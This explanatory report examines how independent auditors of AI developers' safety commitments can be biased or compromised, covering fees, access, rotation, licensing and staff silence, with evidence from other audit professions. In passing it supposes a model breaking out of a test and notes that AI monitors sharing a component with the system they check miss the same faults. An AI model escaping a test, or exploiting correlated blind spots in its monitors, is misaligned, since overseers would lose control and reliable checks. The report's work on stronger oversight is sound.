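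An evaluator's expectations can also affect the decision to stop testing. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 2 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who expects the model to be safe and stops after ten attempts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. One who suspects the model and makes 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance. Both could report truthfully what they saw and leave readers with opposite impressions of the model. Evaluators should therefore report the number of attempts beside the result, and preferably specify it in the plan written before the test.

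### Returning to the same company

In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) use this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* to introduce a study of why factory auditors differ in what they report. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of labour conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing firm.

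In a study by Short and colleagues, auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the team had less experience or training, when all its members were men, and when the factory paid for the audit. Because nobody knows how many violations the factories actually had, the study can't directly show that returning auditors missed any. Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors tend to look where they looked last time and gradually adopt the managers' point of view, while a new team is more likely to look elsewhere. Familiarity can also make managers bold enough to apply pressure or offer bribes.

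Auditing experience, as distinct from familiarity with one factory, may help auditors find violations, but it may also make them more lenient. Managers of these auditors told the researchers that experience teaches tricks, such as how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the visit. But studies of government inspectors suggest that newcomers go by the book and cite everything, while experienced inspectors let minor violations pass because they trust their own sense of what is dangerous. In the factory audits, the less experienced teams reported fewer violations, so knowing what to look for seems to have had the stronger effect there, at least at first.

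An AI auditor would ideally be experienced but new to the company. This is hard to arrange because a developer's systems take a long time to understand, and the permanent evaluators that Charnock and colleagues want would come to know the company very well. An evaluator in their third year may no longer ask why a log begins on the day of the release, because someone gave them a plausible explanation in their first. METR has assessed Anthropic repeatedly since 2025 and now has staff inside the company. The factory study suggests that leniency would be likely to develop in such an arrangement, though that is no reason to assume METR has become lenient.

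### The previous inspection and the end of the day

An auditor's schedule can affect their findings even though it has nothing to do with the company being audited. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel) studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that after visiting an establishment with worse or deteriorating compliance, inspectors cited more violations at their next inspection.

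Inspectors also became more lenient as the day went on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, they cited 3.2 per cent fewer violations with each further inspection. If that decline compounds, they would cite about 12 per cent fewer violations in the fifth inspection of a day than in the first. They also cited 5.1 per cent fewer when a visit might make them finish late. These effects are small, but they come from ordinary inspections that had real consequences for the businesses.

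Similar situations arise in an audit of a safety framework. The team may reach the last of 40 commitments on its final afternoon and find that a record is missing. Asking for it would mean another visit, while accepting an explanation would let everyone go home. The investigators at OpenAI could go back when evidence arrived late, but a team with a fixed deadline might settle for the evidence it had. Carry-over from one audit to the next could instead make an auditor stricter. An auditor who has just left a developer with chaotic records may be too hard on the next one's minor gaps, or may look for gaps he would otherwise have ignored.

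### Judging a decision by its outcome

Following up a suspicious sign takes time, and the explanation is often innocent. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) examines how audit firms treat employees who do this. The researchers asked 96 senior auditors to rate a fictional junior called Sam, who notices something inconsistent in a client's revenue, does extra work to explain it and exceeds the time budget. In one version, Sam finds that the client has recorded revenue too early, and in the other, that the accounts are correct. The evidence that prompted the extra work is the same in both.

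Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 89 senior auditors from two large firms, all of whom had experience evaluating junior staff. The ratings ran from −5 to +5, where zero meant Sam had met expectations.

| | Sam finds an error | Sam finds nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 3.18 | 1.69 |
| Replication | 3.26 | 1.65 |

The researchers call the lower rating a penalty, which is a little strong, since even the Sam who found nothing did better than expected. But juniors compete with one another, and a difference of 1.6 points for luck is large. The seniors apparently judged Sam as if Sam should have known all along whether there was an error. Explaining in the budget file why Sam had done the extra work did not help, although seniors who read the explanation were more likely to see the overspending as a normal cost of the audit. The researchers found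 the same bias in three studies and could not reduce it in any of them.

This bias influences what auditors examine as well as how they judge each other. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, in *Do rewards encourage professional skepticism?*, report that auditors see scepticism as a risk to themselves. They become less sensitive to warning signs and less willing to tell their managers about serious ones, unless a supervisor consistently rewards costly scepticism. In an AI audit, a junior auditor might spend three days recovering deleted logs and establish that the company ran its pathogen test on time. This finding is useful because it changes the verdict from undetermined to a pass. If the team leader complains about the three days, the junior will probably accept the company's letter next time.

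Auditors can make the same mistake about the company. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that people should have seen it coming. Suppose a developer promised to take "reasonable" precautions before using a model internally, and the model later breaks out of a test. An auditor who knows about the breakout will find the one email that warned of it and may overlook the hundred that warned of other things. The auditor should judge the precautions by what the staff knew when they chose them. If the model turns out to be harmless, an auditor may make the opposite error and excuse the company for skipping its tests.

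### Excusing too much and accusing too readily

In the experiment with the fictional company, sellers' agents valued the company too high and buyers' agents too low, judged against the professors' valuation. Bias towards a client is only one form of a more general bias towards the side an auditor has taken, and an auditor of AI developers may have taken a side before being hired.

Auditors may share the outlook of the people they audit. An evaluator who used to do the same research as the company's safety staff will understand why they postponed a test for something they considered more urgent, and may forget that the company had promised to run it. Auditors may also want the company to keep inviting outsiders in. The investigators at OpenAI admitted that this concern can affect how auditors draft a report even when they take no fee.

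Other auditors will have said publicly that a developer is reckless, and will find it awkward to report that it kept all its promises. Moore and colleagues argue that people often adjust their private beliefs to match positions they have already taken, to avoid seeing themselves as hypocrites. If they are right, such an auditor would sincerely believe that ambiguous records showed a breach. An auditor who arrives just after a serious incident has a similar problem, because he has a vivid example of failure in mind and his readers expect him to find somebody at fault.

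These opposite errors don't cancel out, because each developer usually gets only one auditor. If lenient auditors wrongly pass some developers and strict auditors wrongly fail the same number of others, the overall pass rate may be right even though many verdicts are wrong.

Auditors of both kinds are unlikely to notice the problem in themselves. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic experts see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves, and think willpower and introspection can correct it. Participants in the experiment with the false lawyer later received their scores and could compare them. Pacific Standard reports that public-sector experts still thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, and that older and younger experts suspected each other of bias.

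### How far the results apply to AI audits

All of this evidence comes from other professions, so applying it to AI evaluators is an argument by analogy. The studies also vary in strength.

| People | What they judged | Did they think it was real? | Type of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 accounting auditors | Ambiguous company accounts | No | Experiment |
| 112 agents, most of them young adults | The value of a fictional company | No, but they could earn real money | Experiment |
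| 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists | Sex offenders' risk scores | Yes | Experiment |
| 159 psychologists and students | A summary of an abuse case, in about half an hour | No | Experiment |
| 185 senior auditors, in two studies | A fictional junior's performance | No | Experiment |
| Factory auditors | Labour conditions | Yes | Records of real audits |
| Food-safety inspectors | Hygiene | Yes | Records of real inspections |

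Experiments are better at showing what causes a bias, while records show what happens in real work. Only the forensic experiment had both advantages, so it is the strongest evidence in the table. However, later teams have had trouble reproducing its finding about loyalty, though they used weaker methods. The bias against fruitless scepticism replicated almost exactly, but its participants were judging a fictional junior.

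The use of students is less of a problem than it may seem, because the professionals showed bias too, and more experienced people did not show less of it in either the accounting or the forensic experiment. A bigger difference between the experiments and a real audit is the length of the work. A participant spends minutes or hours on a case and never meets the client again, whereas an auditor may spend months with a developer. In that time, the auditor can collect evidence that corrects a first impression, and colleagues can challenge it, but the auditor can also become friends with the developer's staff. The factory study suggests that familiarity makes auditors more lenient, but a factory audit is much shorter than an embedded assessment, so the effect at an AI developer could be larger or smaller.

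Bias probably depends more on the kind of question than on the kind of auditor. The accounting cases and the German abuse case were deliberately ambiguous. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a study of child-abuse evidence. Despite the title, loyalty to the hiring side seemed more likely in that study when the evidence was not blatantly flawed. Liking a company will rarely make an auditor misread a clear record that a test ran on Friday, but he has much more freedom when he decides whether safeguards were "appropriate" or the company "substantially complied".

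A framework might contain 40 commitments, ten of which depend on wording like this. If the accounting auditors' gap of eight percentage points applied to those ten, an auditor working for the developer would pass about one more commitment than an auditor working for an investor. That commitment could be the most important one in the framework.

A direct test on AI evaluators would be easy to design. Researchers could give two groups the same audit file, tell one group that the developer had hired them and the other that a regulator had, and compare the verdicts. Finding enough evaluators would be harder, because few organizations are qualified to do such audits and the test would need about 230 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one among the accounting auditors.

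## Who pays, chooses and oversees the auditor

Illinois forbids companies from tying an auditor's fee to the verdict, but the company still chooses the auditor, pays the bill and decides whom to hire the next year. Suppose an annual audit costs $1 million and the auditor normally has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the client each year. It can then expect about $3.7 million from that client over the next five years. If finding that the company broke its commitments cuts the chance of keeping the client next year to 50 per cent, the expected income falls to about $2 million. An honest verdict can therefore cost the auditor about $1.6 million in expected income without anyone offering a bribe or breaking the law.

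### Four ways to depend on a client

Future fees are the most obvious form of dependence. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets 0, a second team inside the same company gets 1, and a separate organization that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 if somebody else appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms today are grade 2, and the Illinois audits probably will be too.

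An auditor may also sell the client other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that turned out to be fraudulent. Enron brought in well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who ran the account depended on it heavily, so even a large firm can be vulnerable to pressure from a single client.

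The third channel is access. Even an evaluator who takes no money from the developer needs its permission to get in, and under voluntary arrangements the developer can withdraw that permission. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after the review. Anthropic may well decide this fairly, but SecureBio is writing its review while that decision is pending.

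Finally, auditors may have worked for the developer or may go on to work for it. Few people understand how frontier models are trained, and developers employ many of them. An auditor who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to embarrass it, and one who has just left may have to judge their own work or their friends' work.

The Illinois law deals with part of the first channel, and its ban on financial interests may reach the second, depending on how courts read it. A company could fully obey the law and still influence the auditor through access and jobs.

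### How evaluators pay for their work now

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

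This money lets METR refuse fees, but critics have pointed to other ties. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that Joe Benton recently joined from Anthropic, which METR is now assessing from the inside. Several of METR's donors belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI and many personal ties to Anthropic's leaders.

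None of this shows that METR has been lenient with anyone. Donors who worry about AI could even push an evaluator to be harsher, because alarming findings help to raise money. But refusing fees closes only one of the four channels.

Barnes has explained that METR finds it hard to avoid competing with AI developers for staff. It needs people who know current research, because companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of training. Money is apparently no longer the main obstacle to hiring, since Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to find enough researchers despite its fundraising.

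METR does accept large amounts of free computing from the companies, which creates a technical form of dependence as well as a financial one. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks will tend to miss the same faults. In their model, suppose a shared component makes both of them miss a given kind of fault 30 per cent of the time, and that each otherwise misses it 20 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that *k* reviewers who all share the component miss the fault is then:

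0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20ᵏ

One such reviewer misses the fault 44 per cent of the time and two together miss it 33 per cent of the time, but adding more reviewers cannot bring the rate below 30 per cent. The outside investigators at OpenAI ran this risk when they had an OpenAI model read most of the transcripts.

Other evaluators are funded differently. Epoch AI's *Support us* states that the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with large AI companies, such as Google. Vals AI is a commercial company that tests models on industry-specific tasks. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million from investors in August. Investors expect growth, and the companies whose models Vals tests are obvious customers for an expanded service.

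The largest sums are in Anthropic's partnership with Accenture. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now because it considers the work urgent and there is no settled system for funding evaluators. It would prefer pooled or government money in the long term.

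A month later, Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, who should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic's fees. But the two companies also have a commercial partnership. According to Anthropic's announcement of the deal, Accenture helps banks, health companies and public agencies use Anthropic's models. A finding that those models are unsafe would therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

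### Accountants, evaluators, security firms and lawyers

At least four kinds of organization could audit an AI developer's compliance with its commitments. The table describes a typical example of each, and a particular organization may be better or worse.

| Candidate | What it does well | What it usually lacks | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Drawing samples, testing controls, documenting evidence | Knowledge of how developers train and test models | Consulting work for the same clients |
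| Evaluation group | Testing models, reading training records, spotting a badly designed test | Staff, and practice in giving a verdict on every duty | Need for access and free computing; staff who move to and from developers |
| Security assessor | Checking networks, permissions, logs and the protection of weights | Knowledge of biological risks or of models that deceive | Fees from the companies it assesses, and the sale of repairs |
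| Law firm | Interpreting vague commitments, interviewing witnesses, establishing who knew what | Ability to judge technical evidence alone | Duty of loyalty to the client; legal privilege can keep findings secret |

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) argues that technical evaluators understand model behaviour, that assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to judge everything. She runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in claiming that neither background is enough. Audits of online platforms in Europe offer less support than one might hope for her description of what each group understands. EY had all the expertise in controls it needed, but it was unwilling to disagree with its client, Facebook, and let it define the law's ambiguous terms.

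Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do. The members should then have different ties to the developer. A law firm could interpret the commitments and interview staff, while an evaluation group repeats the tests. Each would notice if the other was unusually generous. For this to work, the law firm must act as an auditor under published terms, because a firm acting as the developer's lawyer has a duty to protect the developer's interests.

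Desai also warns against hiring a firm to assess safety controls that it helped design. Many firms will want to do both jobs, because a company that has failed an audit needs help quickly and already knows the auditor. An oversight body could prohibit this, as American law prohibits auditors of listed companies from designing their clients' financial information systems.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

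The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Every year, plants with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state's pollution control board. The state certified auditors and limited how many years in a row they could work for the same plant.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Together with the board, they divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat by lottery. For two years from 2009, 240 plants went on hiring auditors as before, and the other 233 came under a new system with four main features:

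- The plants no longer chose their auditors, whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, at the same spot and usually within days.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with those of the engineers.

The researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old system, and found that the system barely worked. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeated readings showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors had invented them. Some auditors charged so little that they could hardly have paid for real measurements.

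Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported far more truthfully when someone other than the plant assigned and paid them. The difference therefore can't be due to better auditors, and incompetence was not the main cause of the old system's false reports.

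The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board, made the largest cuts. This result matters most for designing an audit, because more accurate reports would be of little use if companies ignored them. Gujarat added random assignment of auditors to its rules in 2015.

The researchers changed all the features together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. No longer needing to please the plant may have been enough to make auditors honest, or they may have become honest because they knew an engineer might return to check their work. Copying only the cheapest feature would be risky, since it may not be the one that made the difference.

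### Copying Gujarat with a dozen developers

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors. In AI, about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025, and only a handful of organizations could audit them well. An AI audit scheme could still copy Gujarat's central payment system almost unchanged. A regulator would set the fee in advance, collect it from each developer and pay the auditor regardless of the verdict.

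Random assignment is harder. Suppose there are three qualified auditors. If one sells software with the developer and another has just hired the developer's head of testing, only the third is left. Even with all three available, each would audit the same few companies repeatedly, so the whole industry could learn which auditors are severe. But most of the benefit probably comes from taking the choice away from the developer, and a regulator can do that without a lottery. It could appoint the auditor with the right expertise and the fewest ties to the developer, and publish its reasons.

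Repeat checks would work well for some commitments. A second team could draw eight of 40 commitments at random and re-examine the evidence. If the first auditor had wrongly passed three, the second team would have a 50 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them. If the auditor made three such errors in each of four audits, the chance of drawing at least one across all four would be 94 per cent. That should discourage carelessness, provided the second team can recognize a wrong pass.

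AI audits differ most from pollution audits on this last condition. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but auditors may disagree about whether safeguards were "appropriate" even when they have all done their work properly. Paying the first auditor for agreeing with the second would then reward him for guessing the second's opinion. A scheme could pay for accuracy only on factual findings, such as the date of a test or the number of releases without one, and use repeat checks on vaguer commitments only to measure how much auditors differ.

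Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could close them. An AI developer that expects a fine of at most $1 million may not change its behavior, even after an accurate audit.

### Pooled money and public money

A common fund would be the simplest way to stop an auditor's verdict from affecting its next fee. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, bring together its founding members to provide the first money. This would be quick to set up, but the audited companies would collectively remain in charge. No single company could punish an auditor for a harsh verdict, but they might all prefer a fund that hires lenient auditors. Letting an outside board choose the auditors while the developers pay for the fund would avoid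 most of this problem.

The fund would need a modest budget. If a dozen developers each needed an audit costing $5 million a year, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for their higher assurance levels, the fund would spend $60 million a year. METR raised commitments for more than that in six months. A shortage of qualified people will therefore likely outlast a shortage of money, and more money alone might only raise salaries.

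Government funding would separate auditors from developers more completely, but it would also expose auditors to politics. An administration that wants the industry to grow without interference could cut the budget of an auditor that kept finding breaches, and one hostile to a particular company could reward findings against it. A levy set by law and paid to a body with its own board is less vulnerable to both pressures than a yearly grant.

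### Rotation, cooling-off and disclosure

Rotation limits how familiar an auditor becomes with a client and how many years of future fees it can expect. If the auditor in the opening example had to leave after this year's audit, it would lose no renewals by giving a harsh verdict. It might also be more careful if it knew that a successor would soon read its files. The study of factory audits also supports rotation, since returning auditors reported fewer violations. But plants in Gujarat had to change auditors too, and the new auditors had the same reason to please the plant.

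In AI, rotating auditors also loses knowledge that is slow to acquire. A team that changed every year would spend much of its time learning basics such as where the logs are. If three qualified auditors took turns of three years each, the first would return after six years away, when few of its old contacts may remain. Changing the person in charge while keeping most of the team would preserve more of this knowledge. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years.

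To limit conflicts of interest from job moves, Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods both for auditors who join developers and for developers' staff who become auditors. The first seems more important, because an auditor who hopes for an offer from the company has a reason to be lenient throughout the audit, while a former employee may be fair or even resentful. A long ban on former employees would also exclude many of the people best able to find a problem. METR could instead keep recent arrivals from Anthropic away from anything they worked on there, and tell readers it has done so.

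Disclosing conflicts of interest is the least demanding remedy and probably the least effective. Readers of an audit report need to know that the developer supplied $400,000 of computing or runs a joint business with the auditor, but they may not know what to do with the information. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than advisers who did not disclose theirs, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough. Auditors can also disclose ties that they should have ended instead.

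The AI Evaluator Forum, a consortium of evaluation groups formed in late 2025, issued a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A standard like this helps small evaluators negotiate with developers, because they can refuse bad terms without seeming difficult and expect their competitors to refuse them too. But it binds only those who adopt it, so a developer may still find an evaluator that has not adopted it.

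In September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter with narrower minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to AFP, the conditions are that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds. METR appears to meet all three, but Accenture appears to fail the second because of its joint business with Anthropic. The third condition still allows the developer to pay the evaluator and to choose a different one next year, so it doesn't solve the problem of the $1.6 million.

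### Who inspects the auditors

Accreditation can keep out incompetent auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered programme with a separate endorsement for each specialty, so that an expert in network security could not sign off a test of biological knowledge. But an accreditor mostly sees an auditor's qualifications and procedures, and the temptation to be lenient comes later, with a particular client, as it did for Gujarat's certified auditors.

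Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Several of them work for organizations that it would oversee. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee, so the firms it inspects do not control its budget.

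Researchers have found reasonable evidence that PCAOB inspections improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux studied foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, comparing those the PCAOB could inspect with those in countries that refused to let its inspectors in. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings surprises after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

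Both results are indirect, since nobody knows how many of the audits were right, and countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways. The improvement was also limited. In 2024, more than twenty years after the board's creation, its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 39 per cent of the audits examined. The inspectors choose many of those audits because they look risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

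An inspector of AI auditors could examine every audit, unlike the PCAOB, if there were only a dozen a year. It would have difficulty finding inspectors who don't come from the auditors or the developers. It would also have to be careful with sanctions. Many small accounting firms stopped auditing listed companies after 2002, but enough others remained. If only three organizations can audit frontier developers, banning one would give the other two a great deal of power, and the inspector may hesitate to ban a second. Fines, compulsory retraining and bans on individual auditors would be easier to use.

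### California's registry and licensed verifiers

California has taken the first steps towards such a system. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. Transparency Coalition, which gave lawmakers information and testified on the bills, summarizes them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. SB 813 asks the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

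| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Develop standards and procedures for verification organizations | Register AI auditors |
| State's role | Convenes interested parties | Keeps the registry |
| Effect on auditors | Depends on the standards that emerge | No audits without registration |

California currently regulates auditors but does not require frontier developers to hire one. The two laws could matter more for Illinois, which will need to find auditors for its first compulsory audits. The laws' effect will depend heavily on what counts as an "audit". A broad definition might require METR, which is based in California and takes no fee, to register before publishing another review. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

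The term "independent verification organization" comes from a more ambitious proposal by Fathom, a policy nonprofit. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the government would set standards for outcomes, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private verifiers to decide whether developers meet them. Developers could join voluntarily, choose a verifier and receive partial protection from lawsuits if they passed. Verifiers could lose their licences if they failed to deliver those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had described a similar idea in 2023, in which the private body could also impose meaningful penalties on the developer.

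Its supporters hope that verifiers will compete to invent better tests, which governments are slow to do. CNBC reports that the idea is now a key provision of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which Fathom helped draft, and that OpenAI has told one of the bill's sponsors it supports the provision. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed both of California's bills. The companies may support these bills because they want credible checks, or because they expect the checks to be bearable.

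### The lesson of the rating agencies

Scholl believes the verifiers would compete by being lenient. He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them, and if one agency would not give the top grade, the bank could go to another. The government recognized the agencies, much as it would recognize the verifiers. But an agency that refused to give the top grade could lose the business immediately, while the penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later, if at all, and would not threaten the firm.

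Scholl adds that customers may not push for strict audits. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because he will be inside it, but a business that buys an AI model may prefer a developer with an undemanding verifier, since it gets new features sooner and strangers bear much of the risk. Scholl also doubts that auditors face serious penalties for poor work. For example, the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000.

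Bond ratings from the 1970s support his point about payment. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie examined a period when the rating agency Moody's already charged bond issuers and its rival Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The study doesn't show which agency had been more accurate.

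Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. He would rely on licensing to prevent this, because a verifier that loses its licence loses all its clients at once. That is a bigger penalty than the credit rating agencies faced, provided the government is willing to impose it.

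There are two reasons to doubt that it would be. Scholl notes that after Arthur Andersen's collapse, governments avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few were left. There would be even fewer AI verifiers. It would also be hard to prove that a verifier was at fault. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a system that passed last month may behave differently today, so after an accident a verifier could always claim that the model had been safe when it was tested. Regular inspection of the verifiers' files would give the government grounds to act before an accident, based on evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaved later.

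Scholl also considers random assignment, which reformers once proposed for rating agencies. He objects that it would remove the competition meant to produce better tests, because a verifier that gets clients by lottery has no reason to improve. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a public body could preserve competition by assigning the work itself and giving more of it, or better pay, to verifiers whose factual findings held up when rechecked. They would then compete for that body's approval instead of the developer's.

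His objection is strongest against a voluntary scheme in which the developer picks its verifier and gets legal protection in return. The protection makes a wrong pass more harmful, because it would also weaken the legal claims of people the model later harmed. Illinois avoids this exchange by making the audit compulsory, but it lets the developer shop around for an auditor and has no body to inspect that auditor.

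## What company staff and managers tell auditors

In the pathogen case, the company's written procedure may require the safety team to finish every question before release. An engineer on that team might tell the auditor that the longest questions always run last, that the computers are busiest in the week of a launch, and that people treat a test as finished once the first results look normal. None of this would be in the documents, and the auditor would not have known to ask about it.

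Interviews are the best way to learn who really makes a decision and what staff do when a procedure conflicts with a deadline. Homewood and colleagues add that employees may tell a reviewer about breaches they have not reported to senior managers, but also list self-censorship among the practical obstacles to a review.

### Why staff hold back

Nobody has published a study of what employees of AI developers hide from auditors, so the evidence comes from other industries. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 85 per cent recalled feeling unable to raise an important concern with a boss at least once. About 30 per cent feared that others would see them as troublemakers, and slightly fewer feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought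 speaking up would be useless, and almost as many feared punishment. The sample is small and the study concerns bosses, not auditors, but it suggests that auditors should look for motives besides fear of dismissal, since an engineer may keep quiet about a late test because a friend forgot to start it.

Staff have some reason to fear punishment. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17 per cent of the cases to light. Of the employees whose names were public, 82 per cent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. They had exposed major frauds, so the figure probably overstates the risk of answering an auditor's question honestly.

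Employees can also have a financial reason to keep quiet. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016) that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while they were misreporting their accounts. Among those companies, the ones that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. This is a correlation, and companies grant options for many reasons. Still, an AI researcher whose savings are mostly shares in her employer would lose money if an audit report lowered the share price.

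Contracts can add to the pressure. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from them, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). The company said it had never taken back vested shares from people who refused to sign, but a departing employee could not be sure of that. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and an employee may not know whether they cover a conversation with an auditor.

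Legal exposure gives staff and managers a reason to say less. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's Attorney General blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI engineer who tells an outsider about a skipped test might now be creating evidence for that case.

Staff may already have spoken up and seen nothing happen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter in which House Democrats, citing The New York Times, allege that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the attack on Hugging Face. The employees reportedly said the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep the releases on schedule. If this is accurate, colleagues who heard about the exchange had little reason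 to raise similar concerns.

### How managers shape the record without lying

A company can mislead an auditor even if every document is genuine and every employee tells the truth. Most ways of doing this are also normal parts of preparing for an audit.

| Practice | Legitimate preparation | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing documents | A liaison finds the files that answer a broad request | The company leaves out files that contradict the ones it supplies |
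| Choosing interviewees | Managers suggest the people who did the work | The auditor may speak only to people on the managers' list |
| Preparing staff | Staff learn what the audit is for and reread their own records | Staff rehearse a shared answer or learn which subjects to avoid |
| Having a lawyer present | The lawyer stops the employee from revealing legal advice by accident | The lawyer answers for the employee, or tells managers who said what |
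| Fixing problems before the visit | The company repairs a fault and records when it did so | The company hides that the fault existed, or lets it return afterwards |

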